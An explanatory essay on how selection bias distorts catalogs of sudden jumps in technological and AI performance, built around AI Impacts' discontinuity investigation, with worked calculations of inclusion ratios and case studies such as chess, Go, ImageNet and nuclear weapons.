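# Selection bias in catalogs of sudden jumps in AI performance

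## What a catalog of discontinuities counts, and why the choice of series matters

A catalog of discontinuities is a collection of performance histories in which researchers have looked for sudden jumps. Each history tracks one measure of performance over time, such as the strength of the best chess program or the length of the longest bridge span. Researchers compile these catalogs to learn how often performance jumps far ahead of its earlier trend, usually because they are interested in artificial intelligence. The rarer such jumps have been in technology generally, the more a sudden jump in AI would need a special explanation.

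The catalog behind most of this debate comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) explains the group's plan to measure how common jumps are in other technologies, such as old ships, guns and bridges, use that frequency as a starting expectation for AI, and then adjust it for evidence about AI itself. The result bears on what AI researchers should do now. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) points out that gradual progress would leave time to test weaker systems and bring governments on board, whereas safety work would have to be ready before a sudden leap, without any trial and error.

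### Measuring one jump

A *series* is a set of measurements of performance on one task over time, such as the yearly best error rate on an image test. A *record series* keeps only the best result so far at each date. For example, the height of the tallest structure ever built stays level for years or centuries and rises only when someone builds a taller one. The series omits any new building that falls short of the record.

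A *discontinuity* is a single advance that lifts a series far above its earlier trend. Its size, in years, is how long that much progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the time that had actually passed.

size = (new value − previous value) ÷ (earlier gain per year) − (years since the previous value)

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. A series stands at 600 and has been gaining 2 a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800, whereas the old trend would have taken it to 610. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

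Because of the subtraction in the formula, a series that stands still for a century and then gains a century's worth of progress scores zero, since it has only caught up. Because of the division, the size of a discontinuity also depends on the earlier rate of progress. If the series that stepped to 800 had been gaining 20 a year, that step would have been worth 10 years of progress, and the discontinuity would have been 5. An error in the earlier rate therefore produces an error in the size of the jump. AI Impacts calculates that rate as the average gain across a stretch of the series that a researcher picks by judgment, and it requires at least two earlier points to call anything a jump.

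If the earlier rate is zero, the formula has no finite answer. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) gives the example of a brand of scooter whose numbers went from zero to one on its first day of production, which would count as infinite years of progress in one step. The group excludes such cases, arguing that if a first step mattered much, some broader existing measure would jump too. That seems right for most products, but it means that a system that does something no machine could do before will not appear in the count unless someone has been tracking a broader measure.

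AI Impacts reports discontinuities of at least ten years, calling them moderate if they are under a hundred years and large otherwise. The worked example falls just short of large. For AI, the lower threshold matters more. The group's older page on AGI treated a 2007 advance in computer chess as a discontinuity of a little over five years. The chess series from 1984 to 2018 has no discontinuities under the later investigation's ten-year threshold.

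A new result can fall far from a trend line because progress jumped or because the trend was poorly known. If earlier results are few or scattered, almost any new one will fall some distance from a line drawn through them. AI Impacts therefore reserves the word *robust* for a discontinuity that a researcher judged to be a clear break from a well-established trend. For example, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) examines records for the warmest temperature at which materials superconduct, or conduct electricity without resistance. A material found in 1986 was 26 years ahead of the trend, but the paper did not count it as robust because the earlier records had been uneven. It did count a material found in 1987, which was 140 years ahead. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' work on this question, acknowledges that these were her own judgments.

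A catalog of discontinuities counts sudden jumps, so it can miss a change in the rate of progress. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until shortly after the first jet-propelled record car, and then by 164 a year. AI Impacts still finds no discontinuity of ten years when it measures against a straight line through all the records, because the new records came so close together that none was far above the one before. Even so, discontinuities and changes in growth rate tend to occur together. Grace noticed a sharp change of growth rate in 15 of the group's 38 series, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that someone should check.

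### Three uses of a catalog

Most entries are in a catalog because someone thought of them, and people think of things that stood out. *Selection on the outcome* means choosing series because they jumped, or because people noticed them through something a jump had made famous. How much harm this does depends on what the catalog is used for.

One well-documented case is enough to show that sudden jumps can happen, however it was found. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength. In 1945, nuclear weapons reached around 4,500 times its strength. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled some seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Even if a researcher found this case by searching history for the most extreme example, it refutes the claim that technology never leaps, unless the data are wrong.

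A catalog can also be used to study the circumstances in which jumps occur, but selection on the outcome makes this risky. Explaining how a single jump came about is still safe. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace's explanation is that aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed could not appear in a series of Atlantic crossings until they reached a threshold, the ability to fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first crossing then added years of improvement to the series at once. Whether this explanation is correct depends on the history of aviation, not on what else is in the catalog.

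A catalog built by looking for jumps is poor evidence about what causes them, because it has too few cases where the same conditions led to nothing abrupt. Nuclear weapons, for example, came with newly discovered physics and enormous spending, but to judge whether these make jumps more likely, one also needs to know how often they occurred without a jump. Grace has this problem with basic science. Two of her large jumps, the atomic bomb and the 1987 superconductor, closely followed major scientific advances. She guesses that the twentieth century had about 70 advances of similar rank, and she cannot tell whether such advances favor jumps or are simply numerous enough that a couple would appear in her list anyway.

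Selection can even create a false pattern. Grace found 4.6 discontinuities per series among what she calls product features, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 among everything else. She warns that two kinds of series might jump equally often while outsiders are better at spotting the jumps in one of them. Suppose there are 100 series about ships and buildings and 100 about laboratory quantities, and 10 of each contain a jump. Giant ships are widely noticed, so the catalog includes 8 of the 10 ship and building series with jumps but only 2 of the 10 laboratory series with jumps. If it also includes 10 smooth series of each kind, then 8 of its 18 ship and building series show a jump (44%), compared with 2 of its 12 laboratory series (17%), even though the true rate is 10% for both.

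A catalog cannot show how common jumps are if its series were chosen because they jumped. The share of series with jumps then reflects the compiler's success at finding them. AI Impacts found at least one large robust discontinuity in 32% of its series, and Grace writes that this could at best inform an upper bound for an arbitrary series. An upper bound of 32% is consistent with a true figure of 25% or 1%, which would call for very different expectations about AI. Even that bound is uncertain, because the group examined some series over only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that window. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had compiled his own catalog by looking for jumps, writes in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) that such collections cannot estimate prevalence. In a reply, the AI Impacts side agreed that this was true of their collection.

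AI Impacts' changes of mind show how much the apparent frequency of jumps depends on the search. On its AGI page, the group described the base rate of large jumps as extremely low, when it had verified around five discontinuities of more than ten years. By 2020 it had traced 63 events that produced discontinuities of that size, and Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few. Then the group received better suggestions, found cases through more systematic methods that nobody had noticed by eye, and came across jumps in places where it was not especially looking.

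### Who relies on the frequency

People who expect AI to progress smoothly need discontinuities to be rare. Their main theoretical argument, from Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, does not use "smooth" to mean slow. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, lists him as expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, but no discontinuity around human-level AI. Historical counts are used to support the case for smooth progress. In a written discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky in December 2021, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that advances in past technology, including computer science, were spread over many contributors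 rather than concentrated in a few large jumps. He concluded that a theory on which AGI arrives through one extremely large leap should be assigned a much lower probability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden transition, argues mostly from single cases. Alexander lists nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aircraft and the Go program AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's favorites. These cases show that leaps can happen, which few people deny. Numerical support for sudden progress comes from people like Sempere, who judged that 12 of 50 technologies (24%) had seen a big discontinuity. He lowered that to about 10% for large, robust discontinuities and then raised it to around 30% for AI, by his own account without a principled method. One respondent in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (2021) accepted 24% as the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's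 history but still put the chance for AI far below 5%, because the dispute concerned a much more specific event than a jump at any time in AI's development.

A series is much more likely to contain a jump somewhere in its history than in any particular year, so the same catalog can be cited to suggest that jumps are common or that they are rare. In AI Impacts' data, 32% of series contain a large robust discontinuity, but the average rate is about 0.1% per series per year. Such jumps account for 14% of all progress on average. All three figures depend on how the series were selected.

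Yudkowsky thinks none of this bears on AI. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that whether some compact algorithm for human-level reasoning exists is a fact about the physical world, and that it is hard to see why bridge lengths should be any guide to it. Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, replied that the comparison assumes very little likeness between bridges and AI. It is only meant to show how often a single innovation greatly improves something that people are putting a lot of resources into improving. Better sampling cannot settle whether bridges and AI are alike enough for that. But if Cotra is right, measures that nobody was working hard to improve should count for little in the catalog. The Paris Gun of 1918, for example, fired shells some 25 miles up when the previous record was about one mile, but Grace suspects that such a gun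 had been feasible for some time and that nobody had wanted one.

### Where choice enters

The compiler's choices affect the count of discontinuities by determining which series enter the catalog, which attempts show up in those series, and how each series is measured.

To add an entry to the catalog, the compiler must choose a measure as well as a technology. AI Impacts lists eight possible measures for cotton gins, from output per minute in a laboratory to the number of injured workers, and one machine may change some of them greatly and others barely. Nuclear weapons were a vast discontinuity in energy per unit of weight but not clearly an advance in cost-effectiveness. The remedy for selection bias is a *sampling frame*, a list from which the compiler draws series, fixed before anyone looks at their shapes. Without one, the size of the bias depends on the *inclusion ratio*, which is how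 many times more likely a series with a jump is to enter the catalog than a series without one.

Failed attempts are easy to overlook. Between 1857 and 1866, engineers tried five times to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The series of transatlantic message speeds shows two enormous jumps, in 1858 and 1866, but not the three failures. Leaving out the failures doesn't affect the size of the jumps, but it matters for estimating how likely a bold new approach is to produce one. In AI, that question often concerns an *imported method*, a general technique developed elsewhere and applied to a domain that had used its own specialised techniques. A successful imported method sets a new *state of the art*, the best published result on a benchmark at that date, but an unsuccessful one leaves the record series just as it would be if nobody had tried.

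Measurement choices affect every series in a catalog, however it was selected. One choice is the *endpoints*, the first and last observations included. AI Impacts judged AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, against only two earlier years of results. Claims that a machine suddenly overtook people also depend on the *human baseline*, the human performance with which the system's score is compared, since a system can pass an amateur years before it passes a champion. Results also depend on the scale and the shape of the expected trend. For the steamship Great Eastern, these choices make the difference between a discontinuity of about 400 years and one of 11 or 13.

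## How the existing catalogs found their series

To judge how far selection has shaped a catalog, a reader has to find out how the compiler first heard of each series and what the compiler was looking for at the time. The reader also needs to know when people began recording the measure, why the compiler chose it over similar measures, and why other candidates dropped out. Suppose two catalogs contain the same series of bridge spans. One compiler copied it from a handbook of engineering records, while the other asked friends to name something that had progressed suddenly. Only the compiler with the handbook would have included the series if it had been smooth.

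### From ninety suggestions to 38 series

From the start, AI Impacts asked for examples of technological change that might have been discontinuous. It collected around ninety suggestions, many of them in answer to questions it posted on Facebook and Quora, and others from personal contacts and a bounty on its website. The researchers also searched Google Images for abrupt graphs and noted their subjects, and they came across more candidates while working on the ones they had.

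AI Impacts (2015) announced a bounty for examples of large discontinuities in August 2015 and closed it in November 2016. It offered around $50 to $500 for each good example, and nothing for a smooth series. AI Impacts knew of only two large discontinuities at the time. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* publicized the offer and used nuclear weapons as an example of a jump. The image search is the clearest case of selection on the outcome, because each graph was chosen for its shape.

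Some people suggested a trend, such as building heights, and others a particular thing, such as the Burj Khalifa. AI Impacts then had to find measures for these suggestions. In its example, a tip that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997 might lead the group to look for data on hook strength over time, annual spending on hooks, or how many fish one hook could catch. It preferred measures that seemed likely to contain a jump, so the same preference could affect both which technologies it chose and what it measured about them.

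AI Impacts dropped many suggestions because it found no relevant data. Requiring data favors things people kept records of, and it is hard to say whether those jump more or less than other things. But AI Impacts sometimes accepted very little data if it could at least judge whether one particular development had been discontinuous, and this exception did favor jumps. For example, it had no long series for the size of ships in general, so it compared the Great Eastern with the largest Royal Navy ships. Two of the catalog's 38 series, one for each measure of ship size, were included to assess that one ship. A technology with equally sparse records but smooth progress would have been left out, because it had no suspected jump to assess.

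Some of the group's practices made it less likely to find jumps. It left out measures that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Katja Grace's street around the time her household discovered a cheap grocery store. It also did its most thorough research on the periods that mattered for deciding whether a discontinuity had occurred. Extra research into the years before a suspected jump tends to shrink the jump, because it turns up intermediate records that a quick search would miss. For example, breech-loading rifles do not seem to have been a discontinuity in firing rate, because other guns already fired about as fast.

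The group never examined, or never finished examining, about fifty of the suggestions. If the researchers began with the most promising candidates, these fifty would contain fewer jumps than the catalog does. Examining them fully would test this, and would separate the bias in what people suggested from any bias in what the researchers chose to work on. The catalog would still not be representative, because the fifty suggestions came by the same routes as the rest.

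The investigation ended with 38 series in about 21 areas, although Grace gave the number as 37 when she announced the results in April 2020. AI Impacts found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of the series and a large robust one in 12. The group describes its collection as "heavily skewed" toward large discontinuities, so it treats the frequency it found as only an upper bound. It had wanted to learn roughly how easy large discontinuities are to find, which a search for jumps can show.

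The other 18 series had no discontinuity of ten years, even though the group had favored jumps at nearly every stage. Some were extra measures of a technology that jumped on another measure, but seven whole areas had no such discontinuity: image recognition, telecommunications, particle accelerators, syphilis treatment, land speed, chess and breech-loading rifles. People's hunches about where progress had been sudden were evidently unreliable, which limits how strongly a search that starts from hunches can select for jumps.

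### One jump in several series

Compilers also decide how many series to draw from each area. AI Impacts tried to avoid measures very close to one it already knew contained a jump, but several of its series still have jumps from the same event. Its 14 large robust discontinuities came from ten events, which affected 12 series in nine areas.

| Area | Event | Series with a large robust discontinuity |
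|---|---|---|
| Structure heights | Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 3 |
| Ship size | Great Eastern, 1858 | 2 |
| Transatlantic message speed | Telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 | 1 |
| Transatlantic passenger speed | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 1 |
| Transatlantic military payload speed | First non-stop flight, 1919; intercontinental missile, 1957 | 1 |
| Bridge spans | George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 1 |
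| Altitude | Paris Gun, 1918 | 1 |
| Explosive power by weight | Nuclear weapons, 1945 | 1 |
| Superconducting temperature | Yttrium compound, 1987 | 1 |

One Egyptian pyramid appears in three of the series behind the 32% figure, a quarter of the total, because AI Impacts kept separate series for the tallest structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure ever built and the tallest freestanding structure still in existence.

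Counting each area once, rather than each series, raises the share with a large robust discontinuity from 32% (12 of 38 series) to 43% (9 of 21 areas), because the smooth areas also supplied several series each. Particle accelerators and telecommunications, for example, supplied three each. Counting by series but leaving out the two built around the Great Eastern lowers the share to 28% (10 of 36). A compiler who decides in advance how many measures to take from each area does not have to choose among these figures after seeing them.

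### Comparing the routes of entry

If series suggested through the bounty jumped much more often than series the researchers met by chance, the difference would give a rough idea of how much bias the bounty introduced. AI Impacts planned to record the information needed for this comparison. Its public spreadsheet of discontinuities has a column for how the group heard of each case, but the column is empty. Another column, for guesses at how much effort people were putting into a measure, has entries only for the Atlantic crossings. On a scale of 1 to 5, the group rated the effort behind the telegraph cables at 4 and the effort to speed up messages at the time of Columbus's second voyage at 1, with the remark "nobody trying." Such guesses would be useful for every series, because Cotra's case for learning from bridges depends on people having tried hard to improve them.

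The titles of the case studies are a rough substitute for the missing column. Five of the 21 name a single invention: AlexNet, Eli Whitney's cotton gin, nuclear weapons, breech-loading rifles and penicillin. AI Impacts found a discontinuity of ten years or more for only two of them, the cotton gin and nuclear weapons, and the cotton gin's was a modest 10 to 25 years. The other 16 name a general area, such as bridge spans, and 12 of those areas contained a discontinuity.

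On this evidence, famous inventions are a poor guide to where jumps occur. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but American deaths from the disease show no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. An invention can be famous because it saved lives or because it makes a good story, and neither requires a sudden jump in a recorded series. The comparison is weak, however, because it involves only five inventions and a title doesn't always show how a case began. AI Impacts' spreadsheet lists the tallest-structure series under pages about the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, so some of the other cases with general titles probably also began with a single famous object.

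### Series that people noticed because they improved quickly

Before AI Impacts began its search, Grace compiled a smaller catalog without looking for jumps. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace concentrated on areas where improvement was easy to measure, and found that it was mostly incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years.

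Grace discusses this catalog's own selection bias. The problems that come to mind most readily may be those on which progress has been unusually fast or slow. Her clearest example is mixed integer programming, which means finding the best values for a set of quantities when some of them have to be whole numbers. Some solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year, but Grace notes that the field had come to attention "after the fact due to performance improvements." She had similar doubts about her physics data, which came from a report arguing for large-scale simulation, because showing progress would have helped the report's case.

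Grace's data on Boolean satisfiability give some idea of how much the choice of problems can matter. These problems involve deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Programs that solve them have competed in organized contests since 2002. Grace took 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011 and compared the best times. On average, the programs took 35% less time after two years, or 19% less per year. She compared this with a table by the researcher João Marques-Silva, who had picked problems to illustrate how fast the field was moving. One of his problems took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times.

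Selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Marques-Silva's times come from an earlier period, the hardware used is unclear, and the 1990s may have been a better decade for these programs. The competition problems weren't a neutral sample either. Grace notes that organizers may have kept the ones they expected to remain suitably difficult. Even so, she advises favoring competitions over retrospective surveys, and problems singled out early over problems chosen after progress had occurred.

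The same concern applies to the figures for mixed integer programming. They come from a test of successive versions of CPLEX, a widely used solver, on 1,852 real-world problems. The testers started with a library of 2,791 and removed duplicates, a few problems they considered too hard and many they considered too easy. In the satisfiability competitions, performance improved by 9% a year on problems that initially took less than a second and by 24% on those that took more than 100 seconds. If solvers for mixed integer programming behave similarly, removing the easy problems raised the measured rate of progress.

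Choosing series because they improved quickly can lower a count of discontinuities, while choosing them because they jumped tends to raise it. A series that was already improving quickly needs a bigger advance to qualify. If a solver doubles in speed every year, for example, a new version would have to be about a thousand times faster than the trend predicted to reach AI Impacts' threshold of ten years of progress. A catalog full of fast-improving series could therefore contain few discontinuities even if individual advances were large.

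This does not hold when the compiler picks individual problems with hindsight. The problems Marques-Silva picked often went from being too hard for any solver to finish within the time limit to taking a moderate time or less. Grace notes that these steps were much larger than the improvements in other periods. A table of selected problems preserves such steps, which an average over the whole field would smooth out.

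### Lists built from earlier lists

When a compiler borrows series from an existing catalog, the earlier compiler's reasons for choosing them also shape the new catalog. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), produced for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, merged data from eight earlier sources. These included Grace's 2013 report, a website that tracked computer vision results, a collection of speech recognition scores and the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings. To learn how the series in the merged collection were chosen, a reader would have to trace each source's selection separately.

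The Swedish chess ratings appear in Grace's report, Eckersley and Nasser's collection and AI Impacts' investigation. Someone who cited all three as agreeing that computer chess progressed smoothly would largely be counting one set of ratings three times. A conclusion can also be counted more than once. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) describes algorithmic improvements as relatively incremental, but it bases this on Grace's 2013 report and warns that nobody had updated the findings to cover more recent progress in machine learning.

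Catalogs of jumps can also bias later work that borrows from them. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a forum post, draws lessons for AI from historical technologies. One reader objected that its selection was biased because it drew heavily on AI Impacts' discontinuities project, which made it less likely to include important technologies that had developed without a jump. People might nevertheless read its list as a survey of major technologies in general.

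Eckersley and Nasser told contributors that the most important results to enter were those at or near the best performance on the date of publication. This preference pushed their data toward record series, though it was not a strict rule. When their software drew graphs that were not already in the document, it skipped every benchmark with fewer than three results, so readers tended not to see problems that few researchers had worked on.

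Other omissions were unrelated to the shape of a series. When Eckersley and Nasser imported the computer vision results, their program skipped the scores for Pascal VOC, a contest in finding objects in photographs. On one track of the contest, the best skipped score rose from 36.8 in 2010 to 39.7 in 2013 and 40.4 in 2014. On another, it more than doubled, from 29.0 in 2012 to 59.2 in 2014. The program therefore skipped both a steady series and an abrupt one. Omissions like these make a catalog smaller but not necessarily more biased.

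Unlike most catalogs, the collection also listed problems for which nobody had yet proposed a benchmark, such as learning an important fact from a single example, and invited readers to add others that humans could solve and machines perhaps could not. The project stopped in 2017, so its compilers could not have chosen any of these problems because of a later jump.

### Whether attention came before the jump

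The best-known series in AI may be well known because they jumped. Comparing dates can help test this. If people were already tracking a measure before it jumped, the jump can't be why they began. But a catalog's compiler might still have heard of an old series through a recent jump, so it also matters when the series entered the catalog.

Chess clearly drew attention before its ratings jumped around 2008. It had been a standard test for AI for decades by then. In 1994, L. Stephen Coles calculated that the best programs had been gaining about 40 points a year since 1960 in Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from the results of games. Grace found steady progress from the 1960s until about 2008, when the Swedish ratings rose abruptly and then leveled off. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead at the same time as the Swedish association moved to faster computers. Two other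 rating lists also jumped at around that time without changing their hardware, so part of the rise was real.

Go also had a long performance record before AlphaGo's jump. Until 2000, the Ing Cup offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with progressively smaller handicaps. Grace estimated that over three decades programs improved by about one stone a year, a stone being the unit of Go handicaps. In the Ing challenges, the handicap programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not fall at all over another three-year period. Grace published these figures in 2013, before DeepMind built AlphaGo, so AlphaGo cannot have influenced her choice of Go.

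People disagree about how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, had expected programs to need about another decade to beat professionals. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. After AlphaGo's first professional victory, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage concluded that it was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance. He also doubted that this was the right trend to use, because it came from small teams with modest hardware and Google had put far greater resources into the problem. Others agree about the resources but still call AlphaGo a discontinuity, caused by a sudden rise in investment.

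If Brundage's estimate is right, AlphaGo falls well short of AI Impacts' threshold. At one stone a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a program ten stones stronger than the trend predicted. But AI Impacts never included Go in its investigation, and the board games section of Eckersley and Nasser's collection charts only chess. Neither catalog contains a measurement of AlphaGo, although it is one of the most frequently cited leaps in AI and both catalogs were finished after its victories.

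ImageNet is a much better example of a series that entered the catalogs because of a jump. The image-recognition contest had been running for only two years when AlexNet's 2012 win brought it into the catalogs. For her main data on recognizing objects, Grace used Pascal VOC, whose organizers had begun in 2004 and sometimes ran new programs on old test images to compare results between years. She mentioned ImageNet only under anecdotal evidence of jumps, quoting an email in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, described the whole field as stunned. AI Impacts later named its case study after AlexNet.

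Grace's report also includes a small example of why collecting cases from memory is risky. Asked for his impressions of progress, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled a startling success by Geoffrey Hinton, who led the AlexNet team. Davis placed it at Pascal VOC, but LeCun wrote in his email that the victory was at ImageNet. Davis had said that he did not keep track of the numbers. He remembered the jump better than the series it belonged to, and a compiler who relies on suggestions will hear from many people in the same position.

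Grace observed that mixed integer programming came to attention after it had improved. It was noticed for years of rapid gains, however, rather than one celebrated advance. The gains were uneven, and some versions of the software brought more than five times as much progress as others. ImageNet is the only one of the four series that a single jump clearly brought into a catalog, as people had already followed chess and Go for decades. Four well-known cases are too few to estimate how often series enter catalogs in each of these ways.

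Neither of the AI series in AI Impacts' catalog, chess and ImageNet, had a jump that passed the ten-year threshold, although ImageNet's jump astonished researchers. This is the strongest evidence against the charge of selection bias, because if jumps that large were what made AI series famous, both series should have had one.

However, the threshold is hard to meet in a field that moves quickly. Grace reports that chess programs gained 50 Elo points a year, so a discontinuity of ten years would require a program 500 points stronger than the trend predicted. Such a program would score about 95% against one at the predicted strength. Two series are also very little evidence. Since 18 of the 38 series in the catalog had no discontinuity, two picked at random would both lack one about 22% of the time. Chess and ImageNet could have been found through the same biased search as the rest and both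 lacked a discontinuity by chance.

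## Calculating how far selection can distort the count

The share of series with jumps in a catalog depends on how common jumps are and on how much more readily the compiler admitted series that had them. A short calculation separates the two. Let p be the true share of series with a jump, q the share in the catalog, and r the inclusion ratio. If a smooth series has a chance s of entering the catalog, a series with a jump has a chance rs. Out of N series, the catalog receives Nprs with a jump and N(1 − p)s without one. N and s cancel when we work out the share, which leaves

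q = pr ÷ (pr + 1 − p)

Solving for the true share gives

p = q ÷ (q + r(1 − q))

Suppose there are 1,000 series and 50 of them (5%) contain a jump. A compiler admits 40% of the series with jumps and 4% of the others, so r is 10. The catalog then contains 20 series with jumps and 38 without, which makes the share with jumps 34%, almost seven times the true frequency. The catalog still omits 30 of the 50 series with jumps, and most of its entries are smooth, so the presence of many smooth series does not rule out strong selection.

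The second formula shows what AI Impacts' 32% would imply under different inclusion ratios.

| Assumed inclusion ratio | True share of series with a large robust discontinuity |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 30 | 1.5% |

These ratios are assumptions, since nobody has measured r for this catalog. The first row is included because r could in principle be below one. The 32% figure is an upper bound only if r is at least one.

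If the 38 series were independent random draws, chance alone would leave a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 47% around the observed share. Adding more series selected the same way would narrow that interval but would not correct the selection bias.

A large ratio can also build up from modest preferences. The reply from the AI Impacts side to Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes the group's selection as a series of filters in which somebody suggests a technology, a researcher takes a quick look, and the promising candidates get a full investigation. The ratios at successive filters multiply, so if series with jumps are twice as likely to pass each of three filters, r is 8.

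Using a single r for jumps of all sizes is a simplification, because a jump of 5,000 years is probably easier to notice than one of 15 years. If so, selection distorts the mix of jump sizes in a catalog as well as the share of series with jumps.

### What evidence could fix the ratio

One way to estimate r is to take a list compiled for another purpose and check which of its entries the catalog's compilers had examined. Sempere's 50 technologies can be used this way because he took them from a general list on Wikipedia. According to the same reply, AI Impacts had examined eight of the 50. Sempere had rated seven of those eight as big discontinuities. AI Impacts had therefore examined 7 of his 12 big discontinuities (58%) but only 1 of the other 38 technologies (3%), which gives a ratio of about 22.

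That figure is fragile, since it would have been 11 if AI Impacts had examined one more of the 38. It also measures the wrong thing, which is how strongly the group favored technologies that looked discontinuous to Sempere, who based his ratings mostly on a quick reading of Wikipedia articles. When AI Impacts investigated the eight, it found discontinuities in only three, all of them large and robust.

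A rough adjustment lowers the ratio. It assumes that the five big discontinuities AI Impacts had not examined would have proved robust about as often as the seven it had, and that none of the other 38 technologies contained a jump. The list would then have about 5 technologies with large robust discontinuities, of which AI Impacts examined 3 (60%), and 45 without, of which it examined 5 (11%). The ratio is then about 5, and the 32% falls to about 9%. If two of the 38 contained jumps that Sempere missed, the ratio falls below 4 and the true share rises to about 11%. These figures are guesses based on eight cases.

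This method is somewhat circular, because estimating r requires knowing which entries on an independent list contain jumps, and anyone who knows that can calculate the frequency of jumps directly from the list. Estimating r is still useful for checking an existing catalog or deciding how far to trust other catalogs made the same way.

Academic journals have a similar problem, because they may prefer striking results to dull ones. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows how to measure this preference. Its first method uses replications, which repeat a published experiment on new participants. Without selection, pairs with a statistically significant original result and a nonsignificant replication should be as common as pairs with the reverse. If there are 30 pairs of the first kind and 10 of the second, journals were three times as likely to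 publish a significant result as a nonsignificant one. The paper estimates a ratio of more than 30 in experimental economics and psychology.

Their second method needs no replications. If a study's precision is unrelated to the true effect, small, imprecise studies should produce a noisier version of large studies' results. Departures from that pattern show which results are missing. In research on minimum wages, they estimated that a finding of significant job losses was about 3 times as likely as an insignificant finding to be published. Both methods yield only ratios, so they can't be used to estimate how many studies went unpublished. That limitation wouldn't matter for a catalog, because s cancels out of the formula.

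Neither method transfers easily to catalogs of jumps. The first works because chance contributed to the original result and affects the replication independently. But a second team measuring bridge spans would find the same jump at the George Washington Bridge, however strongly the first team had selected for it. The second method needs a standard error for each result, whereas AI Impacts only judges whether each jump is robust. The measured ratios still suggest that values of 3 or 10 are not extreme, since those ratios arose in fields where nobody was openly offering a bounty for significant results.

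### Several measures of one technology

A compiler who measures a technology in several ways is more likely to find a jump. If each of k independent measures has a chance m of containing a jump, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − m)^k. With four measures at 10% each, about 34% of technologies would appear to have jumped even if the compiler had drawn them at random.

A compiler who considers four measures and keeps the most dramatic one also inflates the share of jumps in the catalog. If the true rate is 10%, this raises the share to 34%, the same effect as an inclusion ratio of about 4.7. The two biases compound. If the compiler is also three times as likely to admit a technology that jumped on at least one measure as one that jumped on none, the share rises to 61%.

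Real measures of one technology are rarely independent. If all four always jumped together, measuring all of them would leave the share at 10%. AI Impacts' data on tall structures fall between these two extremes. The Pyramid of Djoser produced jumps in three series at once, but the Singer Building and the Metropolitan Life Tower, two early New York skyscrapers, each produced a jump of over 300 years in the height of buildings and none in the height of structures generally. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure in existence at the time.

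Broad categories pose the same difficulty. AI Impacts pointed out in its reply to Sempere that his list included both broad fields, such as robotics, and narrow products, such as condoms. Even if jumps are rare, a field containing many technologies may well have had one. Sempere checked this by dividing his list and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrower ones. He suggested that breadth might have two opposing effects, because a broad field has more places where a jump can happen but each jump moves the whole field less. The comparison included only 12 big discontinuities, so it could easily miss a real difference.

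A technology measured in several ways has several chances to show a jump. Whether this biases the count depends on the question. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one commenter argued that a jump in AI could matter on more than one measure. The language model GPT-3 might have continued the trend in predicting text but still have jumped in reasoning or writing code. On that view, the relevant probability is that at least one important ability jumps, and the right comparison is a technology measured in many ways. The frequency of jumps per data series would then be too low an estimate for AI, unless one adjusts it for the number of abilities that matter and how closely they move together.

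### Sizes that pass a threshold

If measurements are noisy, AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, like any threshold, selects jumps whose sizes are overestimated on average. Suppose many series each contain a true jump of 5 years, and measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years. About 16% of these jumps will appear larger than 10 years, and their measured sizes will average 12.6 years, two and a half times their true size. Nearly all 20-year jumps measured with the same error would pass, and their measured sizes would average 20.3 years.

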